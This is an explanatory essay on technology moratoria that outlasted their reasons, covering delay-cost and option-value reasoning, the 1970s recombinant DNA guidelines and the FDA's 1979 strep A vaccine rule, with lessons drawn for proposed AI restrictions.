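# Technology moratoria that outlasted their reasons: what they cost, how they ended, and what this means for restrictions on AI

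## What a moratorium is and how the cost of delay is measured

A moratorium is a halt that the people imposing it present as temporary. Governments, research funders and scientists themselves have halted work on genetic engineering, certain crops and experiments with dangerous viruses, usually to gain time to find out how dangerous the work was, and some people now want a moratorium on artificial intelligence (AI). Some past halts outlasted the reasons for them. This is hard to notice because when a restriction holds back a technology that would have helped, people fall ill or die of causes that were already there, and hardly anyone connects their deaths with the rule. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a polemic against American drug regulation, puts these dead in "an invisible graveyard". When a permitted technology hurts people, by contrast, the victims can be identified, and they have doctors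 and often lawyers.

### Kinds of restriction, and how they end

SRM360, a website about proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, defines a moratorium as a temporary prohibition and a ban as a permanent one. These labels are a poor guide to what happens in practice. Among the ways a pause on AI could go wrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban" (Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). Bans are rarely complete prohibitions, according to *An anatomy of digital technology bans*. Knowing who imposed a halt and what it leaves legal is more useful than knowing whether it is called a moratorium or a ban.

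A statutory ban is a law that forbids an activity to everyone, including private firms. Italy's ban on nuclear power is an example from AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies on technologies that people held back from. A funding pause is narrower, because the government refuses to pay for certain research but privately funded work stays legal. The United States paused funding for gain-of-function experiments, which make a pathogen more infectious or more deadly. In a voluntary halt, researchers or companies agree among themselves to stop, and only their colleagues' disapproval holds them to it. Biologists did this in 1974 with some experiments on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources).

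A de facto moratorium is a halt that no rule requires. It can happen because officials fail to decide, or because researchers and funders stay away. International law does not ban solar geoengineering, for example, but AI Impacts found that climate scientists and activist groups had effectively prevented research on it.

Any of these can have a chilling effect, which is the loss of permitted work because people fear, or wrongly believe, that a rule covers it. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes that nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England for centuries because of a widespread but mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them. The effect can begin before a rule exists. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans cites a finding that patenting on medical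 implants fell by 35 percent after the prospect of wider product liability arose.

Restrictions end in several ways. A rule with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless someone renews it. A legislature or agency can repeal a rule, or replace it with a review system that grants permission case by case. A court can strike it down. A rule can also remain law after people stop applying it, in which case it may still deter those who know about it. Restrictions can also end gradually, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats termination as one special case of relaxing a restriction.

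Drafters can use some provisions to influence how a moratorium ends. A review trigger is a date, event or measured value that obliges someone to reconsider the rule. An evidence standard states what must be shown, by whom and to whom, before anyone lifts or keeps the rule. A snap-back clause automatically restores a lifted restriction if a stated warning sign appears.

### Two errors, unequal blame

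A regulator can err by permitting something harmful or by holding back something good. The statistical labels for these errors are best avoided because sources use them inconsistently. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an analysis of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calls the approval of a harmful drug a type 1 error, while *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) calls the same error type II. A false alarm is a special case of holding back something good, in which the restriction was imposed against a danger that turned out not to exist or to be negligible.

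Officials have good reason to fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a useful one. In 1974 the head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, said he could find no case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug (quoted in *FDA Policies Kill*, an opinion column by Williams, 2018). Viscusi and Zeckhauser recall teaching decision analysis to FDA officials in the early 1980s and asking them why they would not act on their best estimate of an uncertain risk. Most answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had never approved thalidomide for morning sickness, so the officials were citing one of the agency's great successes as a reason to risk delaying useful drugs.

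People who are not regulators feel the same pull. Viscusi asked 91 American state judges to imagine running a drug company that could market either of two agents used in medical scans. The old one killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but some scientists put its risk at zero and others as high as one in 50,000. Although the new agent was safer by the best estimate, 57 percent of the judges chose the old one. Their main explanation was legal liability, so they may have been predicting quite accurately what they would be blamed for. Viscusi and Zeckhauser add that a company that never switches will never learn what it lost, while every death after a switch is plain to see.

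AIDS patients were the exception. They already had their diagnosis, knew which drugs they were waiting for, and organised. Two weeks after a protest at the FDA in October 1988, the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. The bias can also change. After a 1992 law set review deadlines and let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more staff, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003.

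It is harder to say how far the FDA still leans towards caution. Of 548 new drugs it approved between 1975 and 1999, 16 were later withdrawn from the market. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that if very few approved drugs are withdrawn, the regulator is almost certainly too strict, but this seems too quick. They also observe that agencies hate to admit past errors and so leave bad drugs on sale, which could explain a low number of withdrawals just as easily as strict approval could.

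### What waiting can buy

A respectable case for restricting a technology that is probably safe goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which discusses projects such as clearing a forest. The argument holds even without any special dislike of risk, provided that the outcome is uncertain, the step can't be undone, and we may know more later.

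Take a technology that a government can release now or hold back for one period. The numbers are invented. With a probability of 80 percent the technology is safe and yields a benefit of 50 in each of two periods. With a probability of 20 percent it is harmful and does net damage of 150 in each period, and once it is out nobody can recall it. Release now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

A permanent ban is worth 0, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours release. But suppose one period of laboratory study would settle whether the technology is safe. A government that waits gets nothing in the first period and then releases the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, or 20 more than releasing it immediately. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the term "quasi-option value" for the amount by which waiting beats the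 better of immediate release and a permanent ban.

Where does the 20 come from? A government that waited and learned nothing would face the same gamble in the second period, worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 10. The study raises that 10 to 40, so the information is worth 30. The price of getting it is the expected benefit of the first period, which is 10. In Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the value of the information is the general expression

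E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0),

where B is the second-period benefit of release and E stands for the expected value. It can never be negative, since choosing after the facts are in is at least as good as choosing before.

It can easily be zero, though, and then waiting only causes a loss. The result also changes if the government can recall the technology after one bad period, because the government can then learn from its use and still stop it.

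| Situation | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| No recall; laboratory study settles the question | 20 | 40 |
| No recall; waiting teaches nothing | 20 | 10 |
| Recall possible; harm shows only in use | 50 | 10 |
| Recall possible; laboratory study settles the question | 50 | 40 |

Much of the disagreement among economists about delaying AI is about which row of the table applies. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that learns about the risks as time passes, and conclude that adoption should be gradual. Gans objects that some harms surface only when people use the technology. Laboratory tests can catch direct effects but will probably miss what happens once students, employers or voters change their behaviour in response. In his model, the chance of noticing harm equals the share of full-scale adoption. Under that assumption,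 and with no recall, the best policy in the example above is to release at two-thirds of full scale and hold back the rest until the period is over. This policy, which is not in the table, is worth about 23.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. A patient who dies waiting for a drug is as lost as one whom the drug kills. The calculations above already count such losses. They favour waiting because release closes off a later choice and waiting keeps it open. But waiting can close off choices too. According to AI Impacts, nuclear plants were getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to cut the number built. The industry then learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely. A country that changes its mind decades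 later does not get those years of learning back.

Few studies have measured how much option value matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but made less difference than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

### The cost of delay

The ordinary cost of a restriction is its delay cost, the benefit lost because a technology arrived later than it would have otherwise. A first estimate needs three inputs:

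delay cost = yearly benefit once in use × attributable delay in years × probability that the technology would have worked

Attributable delay is the part of the delay that the restriction itself caused, as opposed to technical, commercial or other obstacles.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vaccine is ten years late and would prevent 20,000 deaths a year if it worked. The restriction caused four of those ten years of delay, and the vaccine had a 50% chance of working. The restriction's delay cost is 20,000 × 4 × 0.5 = 40,000 expected deaths. Blaming the restriction for all ten years and assuming the vaccine would work would overstate this as 200,000.

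Now let each input vary over a range that informed people might argue about, with the other two held still.

| Input | Range | Delay cost (deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | 15,000 to 25,000 | 30,000 to 50,000 |
| Probability of working | 0.4 to 0.6 | 32,000 to 48,000 |
| Attributable delay | 1 to 8 years | 10,000 to 80,000 |

Attributable delay is usually the weakest of the three estimates. Disease statistics give a rough idea of the yearly benefit. The record of similar products gives a rough idea of the probability of success, which can be set to 1 for a technology that eventually worked. But attributable delay depends on what would have happened without the moratorium, which can't be observed.

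A restriction's length alone does not show how much delay it caused, partly because other obstacles can overlap with it. Suppose a restriction lasted ten years, and the developers also had a manufacturing problem that took seven years to solve. If they could work on the problem during the restriction, the restriction delayed them by three years. If the restriction kept them from starting, it delayed them by ten. This sort of question matters a good deal in the dispute over Golden Rice, a rice engineered to supply vitamin A.

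The causes of a delay are also easy to misread after the fact. Maas warns that when people see a technology nobody built, they tend to assume it was never viable. In nuclear power, for example, a restriction that slows the industry's learning leads to high costs years later, which then look like a commercial obstacle. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because backers of a late technology would rather blame a regulator than their own technical problems.

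Comparing approval dates across countries gives some measure of how long American patients waited for a drug. The FDA approved the cancer drug Eloxatin in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had done so. But part of such a gap may be due to the company's choice of where to apply first, or to a real doubt about the drug. Drugs that reached the market abroad before the United States had higher rates of adverse reactions, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser suspect that firms take their riskier products elsewhere first.

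Slow adoption of a new technology doesn't change the formula's long-run total if a restriction shifts the whole adoption curve later without changing its shape. A four-year shift loses the equivalent of four years of full use, spread over the time that adoption takes. An estimate of the loss to date, made while adoption is still climbing, will be lower. The formula also leaves out the harm that the restriction prevented. Anyone judging the restriction as a whole must subtract that harm from the loss, though for a false alarm it is close to nothing.

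### Judging the start and judging the continuation

In the two-period example, the government was right to wait even though there was a four-in-five chance it would find that the technology was safe. A restriction can therefore be well judged even when the danger will probably turn out not to be real. The people who took the danger seriously should be judged on what they could have known at the time, not on whether it turned out to be real.

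Whether it was reasonable to keep the restriction is a separate question. Once the study is finished, waiting has no more option value because the government already has the information. If the technology is safe, each further period of restriction loses 50 with no gain. The reverse can also happen, when officials impose a rule in a panic on poor evidence and later research gives them good reason to keep it.

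Real studies seldom settle a question at once. Suppose the probability of harm is 20 percent, and each year of research has an even chance of exposing the harm if it exists. By Bayes' rule, which Gans uses in the same way for learning in the laboratory, the probability falls to 11 percent after one year in which nothing turns up, 6 percent after two and 3 percent after three. The case for an unchanged restriction therefore weakens each year. Whether to extend it depends on how much researchers would learn in another year and what the delay would cost. Bostrom reaches a related result about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his models, both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour a short wait, because fast progress soon lowers the risk and slow progress makes waiting longer of little use. He also finds that a policy that responds to test results does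 better than any fixed delay, provided that those in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

That condition is hard to meet, because an official who lifts a restriction will take the blame for whatever follows and may have to admit that the agency kept it too long. Leaving an open-ended rule in place involves no decision that anyone can investigate. The estimated probability of harm also falls only if someone studies the risk. If the restriction in the example had stopped research as well as the technology, the estimate would have stayed at 20 percent for as long as the rule lasted. Something like this has happened with solar geoengineering. Opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown it to be safe, but according to AI Impacts, the evidence is missing because people have opposed even small experiments.

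## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to the early 1980s: a pause eased in steps

In the 1974 letter that halted some recombinant DNA experiments, biologists also asked for research into whether those experiments were dangerous, a committee to write safety rules, and a meeting to discuss the risks. The meeting, held seven months later, ended most of the halt. The rules that followed covered many more experiments than the halt had. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, loosened them in steps between 1978 and 1982.

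### From the Berg letter to Asilomar

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described her research plan at a summer course. She meant to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The course's teacher, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop the work in case the bacteria spread a cancer-causing gene (Yi, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, 2025). Berg saw no real danger at first, but some colleagues he consulted also had misgivings, and he cancelled the experiment (*Doomsday*, Time, 1977).

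Other researchers soon found much easier ways to join DNA from different species. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They said work with other animal DNA could go on, but not "lightly". The eleven signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists would have to postpone or abandon some worthwhile experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and reports that everyone observed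 it.

The promised meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 people from 15 countries. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that participants agreed most of the work should resume behind suitable barriers. They also agreed that protection should be strictest at the beginning and that scientists should adjust it as they learned more. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

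The reasons for waiting were the ones Arrow and Fisher gave for delaying irreversible projects. If a dangerous organism had spread among people or animals, nobody could have reversed the spread, and a few months' delay was a small loss by comparison.

### How the guidelines matched containment to risk

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, and from that day they bound its own laboratories and the researchers it funded. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two kinds of barrier that researchers had to combine.

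Physical containment had four levels. P1 meant the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain steps, and P3 kept the whole laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so air flowed inwards. In a P4 laboratory, researchers worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets, with further barriers around the room.

Biological containment meant using organisms that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. They put the foreign DNA into either a virus that infects bacteria or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) that could not transfer itself to other bacteria. For EK2, they had to weaken the system further, until no more than about one in 100 million copies of a test gene survived outside special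 laboratory conditions. EK3 set the same standard but required tests in animals to confirm it.

The required combination depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. The strictest requirements applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cut up all of an organism's DNA and inserted the fragments without knowing what genes they carried.

| Source of the fragments | Required containment |
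|---|---|
| Primates, including humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

A researcher who purified a fragment to 99 percent and showed that it carried no harmful genes could drop one level on either scale. The guidelines also banned six classes of experiment, including the release of any engineered organism into the environment.

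The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a standing body, advised on changes. The 1976 guidelines called for a review at least once a year but had no settled procedure for amendment, and the first major revision took from the spring of 1977 to December 1978. That revision added a procedure under which anyone could propose a change, and the NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting. The committee discussed it in public and voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a similar model might suit AI that is easy to obtain but could do great harm.

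The guidelines were probably easier to revise because they were conditions on research money, not a statute. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and some proposals would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risk. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If one had passed, the NIH could hardly have revised the rules four times a year.

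### The evidence for easing, and the steps

The case for easing the restrictions began as expert opinion. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In January 1978, virologists meeting at Ascot in England concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky. The discovery of introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of animals and plants, also supported easing the restrictions. Bacteria lack the machinery to remove introns, so a bacterium that picked up a natural animal gene would probably be unable to use it.

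Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH ran the most direct test. They chose polyoma, a tumour virus that infects mice very easily, so that even a small leak of working virus would show. Their team put the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and the plasmids into K-12 bacteria. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and none of the mice showed signs of polyoma infection.

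The team published its mouse results in March 1979, about ten weeks after the first big relaxation of the guidelines, so that relaxation probably owed more to the two workshops. The experiment tested whether the guidelines' precautions against a hypothetical danger were needed, and the guidelines were one reason it came so late. Cloning DNA from an animal virus required a P4 laboratory because nobody yet had an EK3 system, and the country had very few P4 laboratories. Time described one as a sealed trailer behind barbed wire on the NIH grounds, where "worst case" experiments with tumour viruses were to begin in the summer of 1977.

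A European test supported the result. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, measured whether recombinant molecules containing polyoma DNA could infect mouse cells in culture. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that none was as infective as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so. Both tests concerned a single virus and neither covered toxin genes, but they addressed Pollack's fear that gut bacteria might carry a tumour virus into the body.

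Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, dates the main relaxations.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; the least risky classes exempt |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many K-12 experiments; many researchers need notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for experiments in other host organisms; lighter notification |
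| July 1981 | Most K-12 experiments exempt |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still binding on institutions with NIH funding |

About 80 percent of studies used K-12, so the July 1981 exemption ended the restriction for most of the field. It came four years after the Falmouth consensus and more than two years after the mouse results. The rules for routine work with K-12 therefore outlasted their reason, though they became less strict during much of that time.

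The evidence standard also changed. In 1976 the rule was to start with high containment and lower it only on substantial new information. The 1978 revision suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory.

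### What the caution cost

The best-known project hindered by the guidelines was Walter Gilbert's attempt at Harvard to make human insulin in bacteria. By July 1978 his group had made a precursor of rat insulin in a P3 laboratory borrowed from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For human insulin, the group planned to copy the gene from RNA taken from a human tumour. Unless such copies were 99 percent pure, the guidelines treated work with them as a shotgun experiment with primate DNA, which required stricter P4 containment.

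Gilbert therefore flew a team to England with what he called "a laboratory in a kit", and they spent a month in the P4 laboratory at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, as he recounts in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*. They thought they had found the human gene, but back home they discovered that they had isolated rat insulin DNA, which had contaminated glass plates brought from Harvard, as he explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*. The shortage of P4 laboratories probably explains the trip better than looser British rules, the reason given in The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978), since Singer found the British definitions of the lower containment levels somewhat stricter than the American ones.

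Dirty glassware would have spoiled the experiment at Harvard too, but there the team could have cleaned the plates and tried again the following week.

The guidelines hardly delayed insulin for patients, however, because a competitor, Genentech, avoided them. Its co-founder Herbert Boyer had seen a breach of the rules derail a project at his own university, the University of California, San Francisco. A researcher there had cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The group kept working with the clones for a time after discovering the mistake, and eventually destroyed them. Boyer did not want to work in a P4 laboratory either. Genentech instead hired chemists to build the human insulin gene from scratch, and its bacteria made human insulin in August 1978, the month Gilbert was at Porton Down.

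The guidelines' high containment levels were meant to guard against unknown genes and stray viruses in natural DNA, and a gene built in the laboratory contained neither. Yi writes that synthetic genes bypassed the guidelines, which may be slightly too strong. The guidelines defined recombinant DNA by the joining of segments, whatever their origin, and Genentech still had to splice its gene into a plasmid. According to Gil (1978), in *A Scientific Race*, Gilbert pointed out that gene synthesis worked only for small genes such as insulin's. Researchers who wanted larger proteins therefore could not use it to avoid the restrictions.

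Eli Lilly, Genentech's partner, was ready to begin producing the insulin by 1982. The rules therefore probably hardly delayed patients' access to it, even though they hindered Gilbert's group considerably.

The restrictions also led institutions to spend money on buildings and hindered basic research. Harvard opened its own P3 laboratory on October 31, 1978, less than eight weeks before the NIH lowered the required containment levels for most experiments. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility that the relaxed rules soon made obsolete. Some work moved abroad. Scientists in France cloned fragments of adenovirus DNA under P3 conditions when American rules required P4 for the same experiment. Experiments that scientists dropped or never proposed because they had no suitable laboratory are much harder to count.

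### Who got to decide

One restriction came from outside science. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council adopted its report in February.

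The board matters to the argument over Asilomar, which many people have praised as a model of scientists acting responsibly. Critics object that the scientists were judging their own field. Time quoted the gibe that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) noted that Stanford's biochemists held more than $1.4 million in NIH grants for recombinant DNA projects. Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen's basic technique in November 1974, four months after the two men signed the letter asking others to hold back.

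Defenders can reply that scientists raised the alarm themselves and that the signatories gave up some of their own experiments. They can also point to Cambridge, where laypeople with no stake in the research reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts.

That answer is good for the halt and the original guidelines, but weaker for the easing, from which researchers stood to gain. EMBO wanted its risk tests partly to reduce the restrictions, and it used the threat of European competition to press the NIH. Rowe sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines, helped to organise the Ascot workshop, and ran the mouse experiments. None of this makes the results wrong, and Talbot wrote in 1983 that after more than ten years and millions of clones nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. But outsiders would have had more reason to believe the results at the time if the testers had been more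 independent.

The public later gained a larger role. The advisory committee began with 14 scientists and added two lay members in 1976. From 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six with expertise in fields such as law, ethics or public health, and each local committee had to include two members from outside its institution. By then scientists had settled the basic design.

Critics also object to what Asilomar left off the agenda. Baltimore told the opening session that the conference would not discuss the genetic engineering of human beings or military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control the research, but did not. In defence of the narrow agenda, the participants had three and a half days and a specific question about laboratory safety, and they managed to agree on it.

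The guidelines did not cover deliberate misuse. In June 1982 the advisory committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it considered the 1972 international convention broad enough to cover them. The Soviet Union had joined that convention but was secretly developing such weapons. A ban in the guidelines would not have stopped it, since it would have been only a condition on American research grants.

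## Strep A vaccines, 1979 to 2026: a narrow rule read as a ban

In January 1979, the FDA issued a short rule about vaccines made from group A streptococcus (strep A), the bacterium that causes strep throat. The agency meant the rule for a class of crude old products, but many researchers and funders took it for a ban on strep A vaccines in general. The FDA left the rule in place for 27 years. Nobody has yet brought a strep A vaccine to market.

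### A sore throat that can damage the heart

Strep A infects more than 800 million people a year, according to *Safety of Streptococcus pyogenes Vaccines* (Asturias, Excler and colleagues, 2023). It killed an estimated 639,000 in 2019, according to *Group A Streptococcus* (2025), a report from SAVAC, a consortium that promotes vaccine development. Penicillin cures most infections. Most deaths come from invasive infections and from rheumatic heart disease, which begins with a sore throat.

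Rheumatic fever can set in one to four weeks after the throat infection, when the patient seems to have recovered. It can cause painful joints, jerky movements and an inflamed heart. The National Academies' *The Prospects for Immunizing Against Streptococcus Group A*, an American expert review from the mid-1980s, put the risk at less than 1 percent to about 3 percent of untreated infections. It estimated that perhaps a quarter of rheumatic fever patients develop lasting heart disease. Later strep infections can set off further attacks and more damage. Monthly penicillin injections prevent these, but clinics must find the patients and keep treating them for years, which is hardest in the poor countries where the disease is common.

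Rheumatic fever seems to be an autoimmune disease, so a vaccine against strep A might cause it. The surface of the bacterium is covered in M protein, which helps it escape white blood cells. Antibodies against M protein protect people from infection, so it is an obvious ingredient for a vaccine. But parts of M protein resemble proteins in the human heart, and some antibodies bind to both. A vaccine that contained the wrong part might lead the immune system to attack the heart. Parks, Cunningham and Saul (2025) write that researchers still do not know which component of the bacterium triggers rheumatic fever.

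### Three sick children in Boston

According to Asturias and colleagues, researchers have tested strep A vaccines on more than 200,000 people over the past century, but the trial that most alarmed regulators had 21 participants.

Benedict Massell's team ran the trial in Boston between 1965 and 1967, using healthy children who each had a sibling who had had rheumatic fever. The vaccine was partly purified M protein from a single strain, type 3, and the children received weekly injections of rising strength for 18 to 33 weeks. Over 30 months of observation, they had 18 strep throat infections, none of them type 3. Two children developed definite rheumatic fever, and a third, a boy of six, probably had it. Massell's team reported the cases in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) in 1969 and urged "extreme caution" in further human studies.

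Massell's team compared the three cases of rheumatic fever among its vaccinated children with cases in an unvaccinated group. The team had observed an unstated number of unvaccinated children over 15 years and recorded 447 throat infections, five of which led to rheumatic fever. The rates were therefore 3 in 18 infections (17 percent) for the vaccinated children and 5 in 447 (1 percent) for the unvaccinated. Amsen, in *How to Build a Strep A Vaccine*, a history of the field published in 2026, takes 447 as the number of children, but Asturias and colleagues, who describe the trial in detail, make clear that it is the number of infections.

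If the vaccine had no effect and the two groups were otherwise alike, a result this bad would turn up about once in 400 trials. Without the probable case, it would turn up about once in 40.

However, the groups may not have been alike. *The Path to Group A Streptococcus Vaccines*, a roadmap from the World Health Organization (WHO), casts doubt on the trial by pointing out that all three children had caught strep A before they fell ill and that all were siblings of rheumatic fever patients. Neither point explains the difference, because the comparison group also consisted of siblings and its figures count only infections. The roadmap also notes that the children received very high and repeated doses of a crude vaccine, which is a reason to doubt that the result applies to purer vaccines.

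The most serious problem is that the trial had no proper control group. Strains differ in how often they cause rheumatic fever, and the mix in circulation could have changed over the 15 years. One of the sick children had caught type 18, a strain with a known link to the disease. Massell's team had picked the 21 children at random from 106 healthy siblings, so the other 85 would have made a good control group. But the team gave no figures for rheumatic fever among them. The trial was too weak to settle whether M protein was dangerous, though it was a good reason to run a better trial.

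### The Chicago trials

Eugene Fox and his colleagues at the University of Chicago suspected that other remnants of the bacteria had made Massell's vaccine dangerous. They purified their M protein more thoroughly, used smaller doses and vaccinated adults. A month or more after the last dose, they put live bacteria of the same strain on the volunteers' throats, a design known as a human challenge trial.

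*Protective Study with a Group A Streptococcal M Protein Vaccine* (Fox, Waldman and colleagues, 1973) reported on an injected vaccine. *Protective studies with a group A streptococcal M protein vaccine* (Polly, Waldman and colleagues, 1975) reported on one sprayed into the nose and throat. *Protective Studies with Group A Streptococcal M Protein Vaccine* (D'Alessandri, Fox and colleagues, 1978) compared injections with a vaccine given through the nose.

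| Trial | Vaccine | Definitely ill, vaccinated | Definitely ill, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Type 1, injected | 1 of 19 | 9 of 19 |
| Polly and colleagues | Type 1, sprayed | 4 of 21 | 11 of 23 |
| D'Alessandri and colleagues | Type 3 or 12, injected | 6 of 20 | 15 of 36 |
| D'Alessandri and colleagues | Type 3 or 12, through the nose | 4 of 28 | 15 of 36 |

The first result amounts to 89 percent protection, but injections did not give similar protection in the third trial. When probable illness is included, 9 of the 20 people vaccinated by injection in that trial fell ill, a slightly higher share than among the controls. The vaccines given through the nose or throat did better, reducing definite illness by at least 60 percent in both trials.

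None of the volunteers developed rheumatic fever. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the researchers gave everyone penicillin within six days of infection, and prompt penicillin prevents rheumatic fever. They had also vaccinated only 88 people, all adults, while the disease mostly strikes children. The trials gave good evidence that an M protein vaccine could prevent sore throats from a matching strain, but they could not show whether Massell had been right to worry.

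### What the 1979 rule covered

In 1972 the FDA took over regulating vaccines and similar products from the NIH, and expert panels reviewed those already on the market. The rule came out of that review, in which one panel examined bacterial products labeled "No U.S. Standard of Potency". The FDA describes the panel's findings in *Revocation of Status of Specific Products; Group A Streptococcus* (2005), the notice that later removed the rule.

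A typical product was Mixed Vaccine Respiratory, a blend of chemically killed streptococci, staphylococci and several other bacteria. Manufacturers offered many of these mixtures as treatments for colds, asthma, arthritis and other ailments. No potency standard existed, so nobody could confirm whether the stated ingredients were present, or in what amounts. The manufacturers had no clinical data on safety or effectiveness, only doctors' impressions. Patients received repeated injections over long periods, and nobody systematically followed up.

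The panel cited Massell's cases and concluded that the uncontrolled use of strep A material in such products was an unacceptable risk. But it distinguished these products from the highly purified vaccines then in research. It noted that people given a purified preparation, including infants, had shown no antibodies against heart tissue, and it said explicitly that it was not condemning purified or well-characterised strep A antigens (the parts of a microbe that the immune system recognises). It also argued that the "carefully conducted controlled studies" of purified vaccines left little excuse for injecting people with a crude, undefined mixture.

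The FDA put the panel's conclusion into federal regulations on 5 January 1979, as section 610.19 of title 21. The decision was sensible for the products the panel had reviewed. They had unknown contents, no proven benefit and a plausible risk of heart disease, so patients lost very little when these products disappeared.

### How people came to read it as a ban

The rule's wording was much broader than its purpose. *The Streptococcus pyogenes vaccine landscape* (Walkinshaw, Wright and colleagues, 2023) quotes the regulation as keeping "Group A streptococcus organisms or their derivatives" out of vaccines. The stated reason was that strep A antigens "may induce dangerous tissue reactions in humans". On any ordinary reading, purified M protein from the bacterium is a derivative. The panel's reassurance about purified vaccines was in the preamble to the proposed rule, which the FDA published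 in November 1977, fourteen months before the final rule. A researcher who looked up the regulation ten years later would have needed to find that preamble to learn how little the rule covered.

According to Amsen, many researchers and funders treated the regulation as a de facto moratorium on all strep A vaccine research. This kind of chilling effect can last for decades because it leaves so little trace. A scientist who wants to test a vaccine on people needs money long before needing the FDA's permission. A funder or company that vaguely remembers a ban can simply choose another disease, which is easier than hiring a lawyer to find out what the regulation means. The FDA then receives few applications, and with no refusals to appeal, no official or judge has occasion to say that the rule is narrow. Meanwhile, each new paper that mentions "the ban" gives later authors another source to cite.

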